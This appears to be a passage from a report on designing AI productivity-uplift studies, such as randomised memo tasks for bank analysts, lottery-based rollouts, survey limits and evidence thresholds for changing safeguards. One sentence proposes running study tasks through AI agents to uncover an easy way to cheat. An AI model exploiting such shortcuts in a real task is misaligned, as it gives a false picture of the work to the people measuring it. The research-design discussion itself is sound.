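The small bank could use fixed tasks. Each of its 20 analysts would write six short memos from old loan files, three with the assistant and three without, assigned at random. If each memo takes half a day, the test would use 60 working days, or about $24,000 in pay. If the time for a memo typically varies by 30% after allowing for differences between analysts, the interval for the assistant's effect on time would extend about 11 percentage points either side. A 30% rise in output is a 23% cut in time, so the bank could distinguish the advertised gain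 from no gain, though it could not distinguish an 8% gain from none. The bank also knows which of the old borrowers eventually repaid, so it can check the analysts' judgment against what happened.

A larger bank that can train only some of its teams each month should set the order by lottery. The teams still waiting serve as a control group at almost no extra cost. The bank should hold the lottery before managers start choosing, since they would probably send their most enthusiastic teams first.

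Usage records and surveys are more useful for planning an uplift study than for proving uplift. Records can show which analysts stopped using the assistant after a week. Survey answers are more reliable when the questions are about facts, such as how many memos someone finished last week, than when they are about how productive someone feels. METR suggests combining careful questions with studies of how people spend their time. One interviewee proposed testing a study's tasks on AI agents, which can expose unclear instructions or an easy way to cheat before the researchers pay anyone. Agents can't replace the analysts, however, because the trial measures what people do with the tool.

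How strong the evidence must be also depends on which mistake is worse. A small test is enough reason for a bank to try the assistant for three months, since it can cancel. An AI company may likewise add safeguards based on a small test, but Paskov and colleagues would want several studies of different designs to agree before it removed safeguards.
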